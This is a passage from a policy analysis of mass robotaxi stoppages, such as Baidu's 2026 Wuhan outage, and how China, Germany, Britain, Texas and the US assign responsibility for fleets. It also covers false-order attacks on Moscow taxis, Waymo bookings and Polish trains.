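Two passengers' accounts suggest that at least some vehicles could still drive. The student's robotaxi stopped four or five times before it finally parked. Lu told Wang that his robotaxi pulled off the main carriageway once the SOS system responded, but City News Service reported that traffic officers arrived with an Apollo Go driver to escort him off the road. Either an intermittent connection or an onboard computer that kept restarting would explain the repeated stops.

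If a lost connection caused the stoppage, it was not the first of its kind. On 28 June 2022, nearly 60 vehicles in San Francisco belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, lost contact with the company's servers. *When Self-Driving Cars Won’t Drive* reports at least four such outages within a few weeks, which left vehicles unable to move for long periods.

### Why a hundred stops are worse than one

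Whatever caused it, the Wuhan stoppage was a common-cause failure, like the backlog of confirmation requests in San Francisco. Independent breakdowns almost never coincide on this scale. Suppose 1,000 vehicles are on the road, and each breaks down independently once every 1,000 hours and takes an hour to clear. At any given moment, one vehicle is stopped on average, and the chance that 100 are stopped is less than 1 in 10<sup>150</sup>. But if all 1,000 depend on one server that fails once every ten years, a mass stoppage will happen about that often.

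Average failure rates do not reveal this risk, because a hundred stops in one evening and a hundred spread over a year produce the same number of stops per million miles. A regulator also needs to know how many vehicles stopped at the same time.

Recovery is slower too. In another invented example, an operator has ten crews in a city, and each needs 30 minutes to reach and remove a vehicle. One stopped vehicle blocks its lane for half an hour. If 100 vehicles stop, the crews have to make ten rounds, and the average vehicle blocks its lane for two and three quarter hours. In general, with *N* vehicles, *k* crews and *t* hours per removal (and *N* a multiple of *k*),

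total hours of blocked lane = *Nt*(*N*/*k* + 1) / 2

which here is 275 hours, or 550 times the figure for a single vehicle. Doubling the number of stopped vehicles roughly quadruples the total. The real figure would be higher, because the crews have to drive through the traffic jams.

A single vehicle that stops in its lane on a slow city street is usually only a nuisance, and its passenger can walk to the pavement. On an elevated expressway, the passenger is stuck, and the traffic behind may be moving too fast to avoid the vehicle. *우한 로보택시 집단 정지 사태…자율주행 산업의 위기인가, 다음 단계의 시작인가* (김, 2026) relays a similar analysis from the Chinese technology outlet 36Kr, that a safe stop can be correct for each vehicle and still endanger a city when dozens stop at once.

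### What to do when the link is lost

A vehicle that loses its link to the control centre can still drive, but it can no longer receive orders or send a request for help. It can respond in four main ways.

| Response | Safer when | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Stop at once | The sensors or driving computer have failed too, or driving on would be more dangerous than standing still | Rear-end collisions and blocked lanes |
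| Pull over | The vehicle can still change lanes, and there is a kerb or hard shoulder nearby | An elevated road may have nowhere to pull over for miles |
| Finish the trip | The driving system is healthy, conditions are normal and the destination is close | The vehicle meets a problem it cannot solve, and the operator cannot recall it |
| Drive to a preset refuge | The refuge is close and has space, and the route is stored on board | Too many vehicles choose the same refuge |

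The choice between stopping and driving on depends mainly on how often a vehicle needs human help. Suppose 100 vehicles lose their link on a normal evening, and each needs help once every 100 miles on average. If they all stop immediately, up to 100 vehicles block lanes. If each drives the last five miles of its trip, about five get stuck. If each drives one mile to a refuge, about one gets stuck.

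In a blackout, the same vehicles might need help once a mile. About 99 of the 100 would then get stuck trying to finish their trips, and about 63 trying to reach the refuge. Pulling over at the first safe place would be much better. A fleet therefore needs one response to a server failure on a clear night and another to a power cut that also takes down the mobile network. The vehicle can tell the two apart to some extent, since its cameras can detect dark traffic lights.

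The operator has to choose safe stopping places before the link fails, because afterwards no server can assign spaces to the vehicles. If 100 vehicles head for the nearest car park and it holds 30, the other 70 queue outside. The operator could instead reserve a space for each vehicle, store the reservation on board, and update it during the trip.

Vehicles routinely lose their connection briefly, for example in tunnels, so a vehicle should wait before treating a lost connection as a failure. The best argument for stopping early is that a vehicle driving offline will miss an emergency geofencing message or an order to stop because of dangerous software. But if vehicles stop whenever they lose their connection, an attacker can halt a fleet by jamming the signal. For a vehicle on an expressway that is otherwise working, the safest rule is probably to leave at the next exit and park, and to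 stop in the lane only if it can no longer drive safely.

A backup connection through a second mobile network would make the problem rarer but would not help if the server failed. Smith and Matt Wansley have called for emergency plans that cover losing communications while remote assistants and retrieval crews are overwhelmed. Passengers in Wuhan seem to have faced this combination.

### The permit freeze and the slow return

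Apollo Go stopped taking orders throughout Wuhan on 1 April. Later that month, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and two other agencies met officials from cities with robotaxis or pilot projects, and told local governments to review their operations and strengthen safety monitoring. This account comes from a Bloomberg report of 29 April that cited unnamed sources, which The Star carried as *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026).

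The same sources said China had stopped issuing new permits for highly automated (level 4) vehicles, which prevented companies from adding robotaxis to their fleets, starting new tests or entering new cities. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, according to The Standard's *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage Bloomberg News reports*. Existing services elsewhere continued, and Pony AI said it was operating normally in four cities.

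A freeze on growth is a reasonable precaution when regulators don't know whether other fleets have the same weakness. The freeze also gave Baidu's rivals a reason to look for that weakness, although it would have been easier to find if the authorities had published the cause.

The industry review ended in late June, and permits resumed city by city. One of the first went to the company Momenta for trials in Shenzhen, according to Bloomberg's sources, cited in The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026). Trivium China's *Shenzhen clears the way for city-wide driverless taxis* (2026) reports that the city's revised regulation on connected vehicles took effect on 1 July.

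Service in Wuhan has recovered more slowly. In early August, passengers could again call an Apollo Go vehicle in three districts, according to 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026). However, 金融科技日报 found that users in one of those districts waited a long time without getting a car. In November, local officials said that Apollo Go was running road tests in the city's economic development zone to prepare for a staged return to commercial service, 虎嗅网's *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国？* (2026) reported. In its third-quarter results, as 杨 summarised them, Baidu claimed an excellent safety record and did not mention Wuhan.

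### Who watches the vehicles, and who could direct them

China already had rules on remote monitoring. The Ministry of Transport's trial guidelines of December 2023 let a city approve driverless taxis with at least one remote safety officer for every three vehicles. The vehicles must send key operating data in real time to the operator and local authorities. They must also store at least 90 seconds of data from before a crash or a failure of the driving system.

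At that ratio, a fleet of 1,000 would need more than 330 officers, a far higher staffing level than Waymo's. But even that many officers could not help vehicles they were unable to reach. The data rules may have been more useful in Wuhan. If the connection failed, the authorities should have seen vehicles drop out of the data stream, and the onboard records should cover the moments before each one stopped. Investigators should have had good evidence about the cause, so the missing report is harder to excuse.

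Receiving data from vehicles does not give officials the power to direct them, but another national programme comes closer to doing so. In January 2024 five ministries invited cities to build cloud platforms that can share sensor data with vehicles and help to plan and control their movements. Wuhan is one of the pilot cities. The programme describes a technical capability, not a legal power like California's to order a fleet out of an area. Even so, a fault or intrusion in a city's platform could affect vehicles from several companies, which would be a new common-cause failure.

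A planned national safety standard deals more directly with what seems to have gone wrong. The ministry published a draft for comment in February, before the stoppage, and the drafters finished the version for final approval on 16 June. According to 凤凰网科技, the standard would require the driving system to carry out a reasonable control strategy by itself when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails. A manufacturer could argue that stopping in the lane is "reasonable" unless the standard or its tests rule that out on fast roads.

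In August, China's legislature also began considering a revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law. OECD's *Autonomous Vehicle Malfunction in Wuhan Prompts Chinese Road Safety Law Reform* (2026) attributes the proposal to the stoppage, but it is an AI-generated summary and therefore weak evidence of the legislature's motives. Under the draft, automated vehicles would have to pass a test of compliance with traffic rules before registration. The manufacturer or importer would be liable for traffic violations committed while the automated driving function was active, unless it proved that the function was not responsible. If illegal stopping counts as a traffic violation, another stoppage like Wuhan's could make one company liable for a hundred violations at once.

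## Who answers for a fleet: Germany, Britain, Texas and the US government

China's draft road law would make the manufacturer answer for an automated vehicle's traffic violations. Germany instead requires a human supervisor who can intervene, and makes the vehicle's keeper pay for accidents. Britain relies on licensed companies, and Texas treats the owner of the driving system as the driver. The US government sets standards for vehicles and leaves traffic to the states, but Congress has not settled whether a robotaxi's behaviour counts as vehicle design or as traffic.

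### Germany's technical supervisor

Germany's law on autonomous driving took effect on 28 July 2021, according to *Sondernewsletter Autonomes Fahren*, a newsletter from the law firm Luther. It amended the Road Traffic Act to allow driverless vehicles within operating areas that the authorities have approved. Under section 1d, which Verkehrslexikon reproduces, such a vehicle must be able to do all the driving in its area by itself. It must also have a technical supervisor who can deactivate it and approve manoeuvres. The supervisor must be an individual rather than a company, but a company can employ that person.

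The supervisor does not have to watch the vehicle constantly. Suppose a delivery van blocks the lane beside a solid white line. The automated vehicle behind it cannot pass without breaking a traffic rule, so it stops, proposes crossing the line, and sends the supervisor the data needed to judge the proposal. The supervisor may approve only if the manoeuvre would not endanger traffic. If the supervisor specifies a manoeuvre that would put people at risk, the vehicle must refuse it. When a vehicle has entered a minimal risk condition, the supervisor must contact the passengers without delay and take whatever steps road safety requires.

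San Francisco's blackout showed how an arrangement like this can fail when many vehicles request help at once. The German Act does not prevent such a queue of requests, because it sets no maximum number of vehicles per supervisor. Germany's ordinary traffic rules would have made the blackout easier to handle. Most German junctions with traffic lights also have priority signs, which apply when the lights fail, so a vehicle that can read the signs can follow them without breaking a rule or requesting help.

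The Act also covers the failure that many people suspect in Wuhan. A vehicle must put itself into a minimal risk condition if its radio link to the supervisor breaks or an intruder gains access to that link. The Bundesrat's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021), which passed the bill on to the upper house, gives the definition of that condition that the lower house adopted. The vehicle must stop in the safest possible place and switch on its hazard lights. This is stricter than the industry standard that Smith criticises, and a vehicle that could reach a hard shoulder would not be allowed to stop in the fast lane. But the rule makes every vehicle stop when a shared server fails, including those that could easily have finished their trips. More vehicles might therefore stop in a German fleet than in Baidu's, though in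 better places.

In March 2021 the Bundesrat (2021) asked for an explicit requirement that vehicles be equipped to deal with signals and instructions from police officers. The final Act does not include this in its list of technical requirements. The duty to obey the police follows only from the general rule that the vehicle must comply with traffic law addressed to drivers.

An ordinance of 2022 fills in the details. It covers vehicle permits, approval of operating areas, market surveillance, and the duties of the manufacturer, the keeper and the supervisor, according to its opening section in Verkehrslexikon. The keeper, usually the company that runs the vehicles, must carry out an extended check before they set off and a full inspection every 90 days. Bitkom, the digital industry's association, objects to both requirements in *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026).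 It argues that because the vehicles diagnose themselves continuously, the fixed 90-day interval is disproportionate and a physical test drive is unnecessary. This is a fair point about worn brakes or a failing sensor. Self-diagnosis is less reassuring about a software error shared by the whole fleet, although a mechanic's inspection probably wouldn't find that either.

### Who pays in Germany, and what the keeper must record

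In Germany, the keeper pays for harm that the vehicle causes, even without being at fault. A supervisor who makes a careless decision can also be liable, and the keeper must buy insurance that covers this. The Bundestag's research service, in a 2026 paper on automated driving, treats the technical supervisor as a new party who can be held liable. The injured person can claim without first finding out which of several companies wrote the software, which is a considerable help when engineers may take months to explain a crash.

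This scheme fits one crash better than a fleet-wide failure. As amended in 2021, the Act caps the keeper's no-fault liability at €10 million for deaths and injuries from a single event involving an autonomous vehicle. Suppose a faulty command causes 50 crashes. All the victims would share at most €10 million if a court treated the command as one event, but the combined cap would be €500 million if it treated each crash as a separate event. Treating each crash separately seems more natural, since liability arises from the operation of each vehicle, but the text was plainly written with one car in mind. Claims based on proven fault are not subject to the cap.

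The keeper must store the vehicle's position and speed, the state of its software, the delay and bandwidth of its connection, each manoeuvre the supervisor approved, and commands sent to the vehicle from outside. An investigator would need the record of those outside commands after a bad fleet command. But the Act requires storage only when the supervisor intervenes, when there is a crash or near-crash, after an unplanned lane change or swerve, and when operation is disrupted. If the dispatch service sends 300 vehicles down the wrong street and each one drives there perfectly, probably none of these conditions is met.

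Privacy is the main argument against recording more. BvD (2021), the association of German data protection officers, criticised the draft because its list of occasions for storing data was not exhaustive. It warned that companies could store data continuously and build profiles of people's movements, and it wanted the law to state when storage is forbidden as well as when it is compulsory. A log of fleet commands would avoid most of this problem, because it can record who ordered what, and when, without recording where any passenger went.

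The Federal Motor Transport Authority may demand the stored data to monitor whether the vehicles operate safely. It may also give universities and public bodies data that don't identify anyone, for research and planning. A person injured in an accident can ask the keeper for the data needed to bring a claim. San Francisco had none of these rights when it tried to find out how long Waymo's vehicles had blocked its streets.

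### Britain licenses the operator

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 splits responsibility between two roles, which the same company may hold. An "authorised self-driving entity" submits a type of vehicle for approval and remains responsible for how it drives. A licensed operator oversees journeys on which nobody in the vehicle is ready to take over, and must detect and respond to problems. Unlike German law, the Act does not give an individual supervisor a personal duty to intervene. It leaves the operator's staffing and remote-control capabilities to regulations.

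Under an earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer pays first when an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself. It can then recover the money from whoever was responsible. As in Germany, the victim is paid before the companies settle who was liable. The 2024 Act adds penalties for the companies. The regulator can issue compliance notices, impose fines, and suspend or withdraw an authorisation. Hiding or falsifying safety information is a crime, with a heavier penalty if somebody dies or is seriously injured as a result.

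The regulator can demand information from both companies, and regulations will determine what they must routinely collect and who they must share it with. The Act also creates inspectors who investigate incidents to reduce future risk, without assigning blame. Air accident investigators work on the same principle, because people speak more freely when an inquiry won't assign blame. Similar inspectors could have helped the passengers in Wuhan, who still have no public explanation.

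Section 93 addresses the problem that Leonia created for mapmakers. It lets the government require traffic authorities to provide details of their restrictions in a prescribed digital form, so that every operator can work from the same record of closed streets, one-way systems and speed limits. When a restriction ends, the record can be updated for every operator at once, but a wrong entry would also reach them all, so the record needs controls on who can change it that physical road signs did not need.

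Much of this is not yet in operation. The government planned to bring forward the permit scheme for passenger services so that pilots could begin from spring 2026, and to have the full system running in the second half of 2027. In December 2025 it opened a call for evidence on the remaining rules, including those for operators. On that timetable, the detailed duties of a licensed operator will not apply to anyone until 2027. The 2024 Act does not set how quickly a remote team must be able to move a stranded vehicle, which is the most important question about those duties.

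The permit scheme gives local bodies some influence. A service that resembles a taxi needs the consent of the local taxi licensing authority, which in London is Transport for London. That authority can raise the problem of blocked fire stations before the service starts, while San Francisco has to take the same complaint to state regulators afterwards.

### Texas asks for a plan

Texas began with very light rules. A 2017 law made the owner of the automated driving system the vehicle's legal operator for deciding whether it had broken a traffic law. The same law barred cities from regulating automated vehicles, so Austin, where Waymo vehicles got in the way of police at a shooting, could complain to the company but not make its own rules.

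In 2025 the Texas legislature passed Senate Bill 2807, which requires companies to get authorization from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles before running driverless vehicles commercially. By June 2026, EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) described new regulations on licensing, emergency response plans and closer oversight, introduced after robotaxis blocked first responders. The state had also paid for the Texas A&M Transportation Institute to study the problem for its transport department. That study, *Identification of Needs and Strategies for First Responder Interactions with Automated Vehicles*, ran from September 2023 to April 2025.

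The company must give the Department of Public Safety a plan that explains to emergency crews how to reach a support specialist while the vehicles are running, how to tell whether a vehicle is driving itself, and how to remove it from the road. This helps firefighters who have never dealt with a robotaxi, but the statute does not set a time within which the specialist must answer. During San Francisco's blackout, dispatchers who called Waymo's hotline waited on hold.

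Texas requires a recording device in each vehicle, but its general law on such devices gives the vehicle's owner control of the data. Anyone else needs the owner's consent or a court order, apart from narrow exceptions for safety research and emergency medical care. If a robotaxi delays an ambulance in Houston, the city may have to ask a judge for information that a German authority could demand directly.

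An injured Texan relies mainly on ordinary negligence and product liability law, backed by compulsory insurance. Texas law treats the system's owner as the operator only for traffic offences, so the owner receives the ticket. In a lawsuit over a crash, the owner, the manufacturer and the fleet company can still blame one another.

### The federal letter of July 2026

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is the federal agency that sets safety standards for American vehicles, investigates defects and oversees recalls (Congressional Research Service, 2026). On 8 July 2026 its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, wrote to the developers of driverless vehicles, reporting "a clear pattern" of interference with police and other emergency crews (NHTSA, 2026). Vehicles had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, and failed to recognise flares, smoke,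 fire and traffic cones. Morrison promised meetings with developers by the end of the month to hear their solutions.

The letter named no company and set no standard that a vehicle had to meet. Morrison rejected the idea that emergency scenes are rare "edge cases". The letter's most significant term was probably "functional insufficiency", which safety engineers use for a system that works as designed and is still unsafe. A company that accepted that description of its vehicles would find it hard to argue later that they had no defect.

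The agency could have opened a safety investigation into the issue, as it often does for similar concerns, but Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026) reports that it had not. An investigation can lead to a recall, which obliges the manufacturer to fix the defect in every affected vehicle. The existing recall system can cover this type of failure, since Zoox has recalled vehicles after one of them entered a fire scene. The repair for an automated vehicle is usually new software, so a recall amounts to a federally overseen command to the fleet. But a recall corrects a general weakness after the fact, so it cannot move a vehicle that is stopped on a fire hose.

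When the deadline passed, the agency published plans for guidance but no binding requirement. Fischer reported that on 30 July it announced a new docket for comments on federal guidance, covering subjects including emergency responders and remote assistance. The official notice published the next day, NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026), summarises the agency's work on automated vehicles since April 2025. It lists emergency responders as a topic at a November 2025 workshop but gives no results from the July meetings. City transport officials responded in September with NACTO's *A national AV framework must address the needs of cities* (2026).

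The agency's main source of data also leaves out most of the problem because it covers only crashes. Under a standing order, companies must report certain crashes, and they reported 517 involving automated driving systems between June and December 2025. NHTSA says its follow-up contributed to seven investigations and seven recalls by July 2026. But a vehicle that blocks an ambulance without hitting anything would not appear in this data, nor would the stoppages during San Francisco's blackout unless they involved a collision.

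The US government comes closer to controlling a fleet when it exempts vehicles from federal standards. On the same day as the guidance announcement, NHTSA allowed Zoox to deploy up to 2,500 vehicles a year for two years even though they do not meet every federal standard. The agency attaches operating conditions to such exemptions and, under its new procedure, can change them through later authorizations as the technology develops or safety problems appear, so it could presumably restrict where those vehicles run. It has much less control over Waymo's fleet, the largest in the US, than over Zoox's small one, because Waymo's converted passenger cars keep their steering wheels and pedals and do not need this kind of exemption.

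### Vehicle standards, traffic rules and preemption

In the United States, the federal government has long set standards for vehicles, such as how well their brakes must work, while states license drivers, register vehicles, require insurance and write the rules of the road. When a federal standard covers some aspect of a vehicle's performance, it preempts state law, meaning that a state may not enforce a different standard for the same aspect.

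Automated driving software falls under both state authority over drivers and federal authority over vehicle performance. Whether a car stops for a fire hose used to depend on the driver, so it was a matter for the state. When the manufacturer's software makes that decision, it is also a matter of vehicle performance. No federal standard covers it yet, so California and Texas have been free to write their own rules, and companies complain that the rules vary from state to state.

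The U.S. House of Representatives' *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026) would replace part of that patchwork. A manufacturer would need a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that its system does not pose an unreasonable risk. The case would have to show, among other things, that the vehicle can respond to emergency crews and obey state and local traffic law. States could no longer prohibit the sale or introduction of a vehicle whose manufacturer had developed such a case. They also could not require manufacturers to report crashes to them. Instead, state agencies could see crash reports in a federal database, subject to rules on confidential business information.

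The bill preserves state and local authority over traffic laws and "congestion management", which seems to leave room for orders to avoid an area. California could probably still issue orders under its two-minute rule, but it enforces the rule mainly by restricting or withdrawing permits. A manufacturer could argue that refusing a permit prohibits the introduction of its vehicles "in whole or in part". The state would answer that a permit regulates operation on its roads, not sale. If the manufacturer won, officials could still send orders but would lose their best means of punishing a company that ignored them. The bill's ban on state reporting covers only crashes, so a state could still demand a report every time a vehicle blocked a fire engine.

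The bill borrows the engineering definition of the driving task, which excludes "selection of a destination or waypoint" and so leaves out dispatch. An order to leave a district works by changing destinations. A manufacturer could therefore show that its vehicles brake, steer and detect hazards very well without examining what happens when its dispatch service sends 300 of them to the same bridge. The required cybersecurity plan covers false and malicious control commands, but it would not cover an authentic command that the sender had not thought through.

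The industry association representing Waymo supported the bill, and unions opposed it, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026). On 10 February a House panel approved the bill by 12 votes to 11. Smart Cities Dive (2026) reported that Debbie Dingell, a Michigan Democrat who had co-sponsored it, withdrew her support and voted against it, but predicted that the parties would eventually agree on a law. Members' concerns included preemption and insufficient data.

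The bill has not moved since. According to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Regulatory Landscape Update*, the House committee that wrote the main surface transportation bill left this one out. The larger bill has its own provisions on driverless trucks, which would let a federal agency override stricter state rules. FutureSearch (2026), a forecasting site and so a weak authority on legislative procedure, found no further action by late November and put the chance of enactment before 3 January 2027, when the present Congress ends, at 1%. Any bill that Congress has not passed by then has to start again.

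Federal rules could still preempt state ones without a new act of Congress. In March 2026 NHTSA began work on performance requirements for automated driving systems, and a formal federal safety standard would override conflicting state standards under existing law. The Eno Center writes that states will lose their powers only if Congress acts, which is true of the voluntary standards that a federally funded industry consortium is developing, but not of a formal standard. The effect of a formal standard would depend on what it covered. A test of whether a vehicle stops for flares would probably displace a different state test for flares, but not an order to keep out of a burning neighbourhood.

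The industry's case for a single national standard is strongest for features built into the vehicle, since designing fifty versions of a hazard detector would be wasteful. The case is weak for decisions about a street on a given afternoon, which federal officials cannot make in time. Representative Mullin's House emergency bill follows this division fairly closely. Federal rules would fix the format of geofence notices and of the guides that companies give to emergency crews, including how to preserve and recover video after an incident, while local agencies would decide when to send a notice. The bill has no preemption clause. It had not advanced beyond introduction by August, according to a tracker entry, and it faces the same January deadline.

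### The United Nations regulation

On 24 June 2026, countries including the United States, China and Japan voted for the first worldwide rules on fully driverless vehicles. The rules consist of two instruments with different legal effects, though NHTSA describes them as a unified global framework. One is a UN regulation for countries that approve a vehicle type before it goes on sale, such as Germany and Britain. The other is a global technical regulation that also suits the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. By voting for it, the US government committed to considering it through its own rulemaking process, but the vote does not by itself change American law.

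The draft global regulation, as NHTSA summarised it, required manufacturers to run a safety management system, submit a valid safety case and be able to monitor their vehicles after deployment. Monitoring matters because a safety case rests partly on predictions. If a manufacturer predicted that its vehicles would rarely need help at dark junctions, monitoring should show whether that was right, and the manufacturer should have to revise the case if it was wrong.

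These duties fall on the manufacturer and concern how the driving system performs. The summary does not mention a record of commands from outside the vehicle, though German law requires one in at least some cases. Separate UN rules cover cybersecurity and software updates. A country that wants a record of who diverted a fleet, and on whose authority, will probably have to require it in its own law.

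### Could any of them order a fleet away?

No authority in these four systems has a power quite like California's emergency orders, but each system has a mechanism that could produce a similar result more slowly or less directly.

| Jurisdiction | Nearest existing power | Why it falls short of a fleet order |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | Police and road authorities can close roads to all traffic, and regulators can suspend a vehicle's permit or its operating area | A closure applies street by street, and suspending a permit is an administrative decision |
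| Britain | Traffic orders, police directions on the street, and suspension of an authorisation | Operators' duties in an emergency depend on regulations still to come |
| Texas | The state can suspend or revoke a company's authorization, and police can direct vehicles on the street | The emergency plan gives crews a contact but no power to clear a district, and cities cannot add one |
| US government | NHTSA can order a recall and change the conditions for vehicles with an exemption | It has no authority over traffic on a particular street |

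Unlike a message to a company, a road closure applies to human drivers and robotaxis alike. It also leaves a public record. But it is slower, because an officer has to stand at the junction or someone has to enter the closure in a digital map. In practice, German or British police who wanted a fleet out of a district that night would phone the operator and ask. The operator would very likely agree, as Waymo did after the mayor's text message in June 2025, but no law would set a deadline for moving the vehicles.

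The request would also not settle who pays if it was a mistake. Suppose the police ask an operator to send its vehicles down a road that is about to flood, and a passenger drowns. In Germany, the keeper would have to compensate the family even if it had acted reasonably. It could then try to recover the money from the state, which is liable when officials breach their duties. In Britain, the insurer would pay if the vehicle had caused the accident, and could recover the money from the police only by showing that they were legally responsible. In Texas, the family would have to prove that somebody was negligent, and the law largely shields public bodies from claims over their response to emergencies.

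An operator therefore carries much of the risk of obeying a request. That gives it good reason to question a strange request, which is healthy when there is time, but also a reason to hesitate over a genuine and urgent one. If officials had to put the request in writing and accept responsibility for its content, the operator could comply faster and the family would know whom to sue.

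## False orders: Moscow's taxis in 2022 and Poland's trains in 2023

A written order from the police protects an operator only if the police really sent it. In Moscow in 2022 and in Poland a year later, people with no authority over a transport system used false orders to control its vehicles. The Moscow drivers received what looked like ordinary bookings, while the Polish trains reacted to a false emergency signal.

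### Dozens of taxis to one district

On the morning of 1 September 2022, fake bookings through the Russian ride-hailing service Yandex Taxi sent several dozen drivers to Fili, a district west of central Moscow. Taxis jammed part of Kutuzovsky Prospekt, a main road into the centre, for about 40 minutes, according to Engadget's *Anonymous claims responsibility for Moscow traffic jam tied to app exploit* (2022). Newsweek described a video, which it could not verify, of a traffic officer trying to sort out the jam.

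Yandex confirmed that attackers had placed the bulk orders. It told Vice (*Hackers Create Traffic Jam in Moscow by Ordering Dozens of Taxis*) that it had resolved the problem "in less than an hour" and improved the algorithm that detects such orders, but it declined to give more details. The company also promised to compensate the drivers, National Law Review reported.

The hacker collective Anonymous claimed much more. According to Hackread's *Anonymous hacked Russian Yandex taxi app causing a massive traffic jam* (2022), Anonymous said it had breached the app with the IT Army of Ukraine, a volunteer group, and caused a jam of up to three hours. The IT Army confirmed its part, but Yandex has not confirmed who the attackers were. Security Affairs (2022) repeated the figure of 40 minutes and reported that the road was blocked for more than two hours. Both could be true, because a jam can last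 much longer than any one driver's wait. But Anonymous had an obvious reason to exaggerate, and a widely shared post claiming that hackers had sent "all available taxis" does not match the figure of several dozen drivers.

It is also unclear whether anyone broke into Yandex's systems. Newsweek wrote that the company had fixed a vulnerability that allowed a break-in, but the statement it quoted mentions only bulk orders. Better access control might have stopped intruders from creating bookings inside the system, but bookings made from ordinary customer accounts would all have passed an authentication check.

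In either case, the drivers had little chance of noticing the problem in time. A fare to Fili is normal, and only the dispatch service could see where the other drivers were going. Having a human in every car therefore did not prevent the jam, although a driver who sees a jam ahead can at least cancel the trip and turn around.

### Fifty robotaxis in a dead end

People have since done something similar to robotaxis. In July 2025 Riley Walz, a San Francisco engineer, gathered 50 people at a long dead-end street at dusk, and they all ordered a Waymo at the same time. Nobody got in. Waymo charged each of them a $5 no-show fee and eventually disabled rides within two blocks until the morning, according to SFist's *50 Waymos sent to dead end SF street in pranksters DDOS attack* (2025). Walz made the prank public that October, and it appears to be the only reported mass booking aimed at robotaxis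 in 2025 or 2026.

Walz thought that Waymo had handled it well and compared it to the end of a big concert. The comparison is a little generous to the prank, because concertgoers get into the cars and leave. The number of vehicles on a street equals the number that arrive each minute multiplied by the minutes each one stays. If a dead end has room for eight vehicles and a normal pick-up takes four minutes, the street can handle two vehicles a minute, and 50 pick-ups take 25 minutes. If each vehicle waits eight minutes for a passenger who never comes, the street can handle only one a minute, and clearing all 50 takes twice as long. (These numbers are invented.)

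The fees totaled only $250, yet the false bookings led the operator to suspend robotaxi service on several streets overnight. The suspension was sensible, but residents who wanted a robotaxi that evening couldn't get one. An operator that responds to false bookings by closing the area gives malicious groups a cheap way to cut off robotaxi service to a particular place, such as a clinic.

Hong (2026), in *A San Francisco ‘tech prankster’ got 50 Waymos ordered onto the same*, notes that the prank happened despite Californian rules that require companies to follow federal guidance on vehicle cybersecurity. In many other markets, United Nations Regulation No. 155 goes further by requiring carmakers to maintain a certified system for managing cybersecurity throughout a vehicle's life. These rules mainly protect vehicles and their systems from intruders, but Walz's group used the app as any customer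 would.

The prank needed 50 willing people, which limits how often it will happen. Louay Abdelkader of QNX, which sells software to carmakers, told Hong that AI now helps attackers find weaknesses and automate attacks much faster. QNX profits from worry about cybersecurity, but the concern is reasonable here because software that could place the bookings would remove the need for a crowd. In a Purdue University poster, *Adversarial Booking Attack for Autonomous On-demand Mobility Services*, Lei and Ukkusuri say that little is known about the vulnerabilities of the systems that match passengers with vehicles.

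### The signal that stopped Poland's trains

Polish trains carry a radio receiver that applies the emergency brake when it picks up a "radio-stop" signal. Railway staff who see danger on the line can use the signal to stop every train nearby without asking permission. In August 2023 the signal had no authentication, so anyone with a transmitter could also use it to stop trains.

On the night of 25 August, somebody sent the signal near the north-western city of Szczecin and stopped at least 20 trains, according to Security Affairs' *Poland’s authorities investigate a hacking attack on country’s railways*. CFTS's *Unauthorized interference in railway operations causing train stoppages increases in Poland* puts the start at about 11:30 p.m., though other accounts put it about two hours earlier. Traffic resumed at around 2 a.m. On Sunday, false signals stopped four passenger trains and three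 freight trains on a line in the north-east.

Police detained two men, aged 24 and 29, at a flat in the north-eastern city of Białystok at about 1 p.m. that Sunday. Prosecutors accused them of sending the signal three times that morning, according to Notes from Poland's *Policeman among those arrested over disruption of Poland's train system* (2023). The Record's *Two suspects arrested following Poland railway hack* (2023) reported that officers also seized radio equipment. The older suspect was a serving police officer. A court ordered both men held for three months. The police force dismissed the officer that week, and its statement appears in Polskie Radio's *Polish police fires officer suspected of unauthorised stopping of trains* (2023).

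The arrests did not end the disruption. In TVN24's *Investigation into series of train stoppages* (2023), Stanisław Żaryn, the deputy coordinator of Poland's special services, described another false signal sent after the two men were in custody. Reuters' *Poland investigates further cases of railway disruptions* (2023) reports that false signals stopped 25 trains in four regions on Tuesday 29 August. Arresting offenders quickly is a weak substitute for authenticating signals when other people can send the same ones.

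The source of the Szczecin signals is less certain. Żaryn saw them as part of a Russian effort to destabilise Poland, whose railways carried much of the Western aid to Ukraine. Railway staff reported hearing the Russian national anthem on their radios, but an anthem is easy to play and is very weak evidence of who played it. Notes from Poland reported that a leading cybersecurity website considered a prank more likely.

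WIRED reported at the time that Poland already intended to move its railways almost entirely to digital mobile radio, with encryption and authentication, by 2025. Such a change takes time because trains and trackside equipment both need new radios, and the old system has to keep working until the last train has one.

### Why a false stop is safer on rails

According to TVN24's *Another series of train stoppages due to false alarms*, the track operator, PKP PLK, said that passengers were in no danger on 29 August. This is believable because signals divide a railway line into sections and normally keep a train out of a section until the train ahead has left it. A train that stops without warning is therefore protected from behind, and its passengers can stay in their seats. The false stop signal triggered an action that the rest of the railway could cope with.

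Roads have no such protection. When Baidu's robotaxis stopped on Wuhan's elevated roads, avoiding a collision depended solely on the next driver noticing the stopped vehicle. A stop signal like Poland's, which anyone nearby could send, would be far more dangerous for robotaxis than it was for trains.

Stopping the trains was also "safe" only in the sense that nobody got hurt. A saboteur who wants to delay military supplies succeeds whenever the trains stop, however gently. The railway was probably still right to design a system in which trains obey every alarm, because a false alarm delays them by a few hours, while rejecting a genuine one might kill a hundred people.

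In Moscow, by contrast, no single order would have done any harm. The jam came from the number of bookings, so no safe response to individual bookings, however well designed, could have prevented it.

### Checking an order step by step

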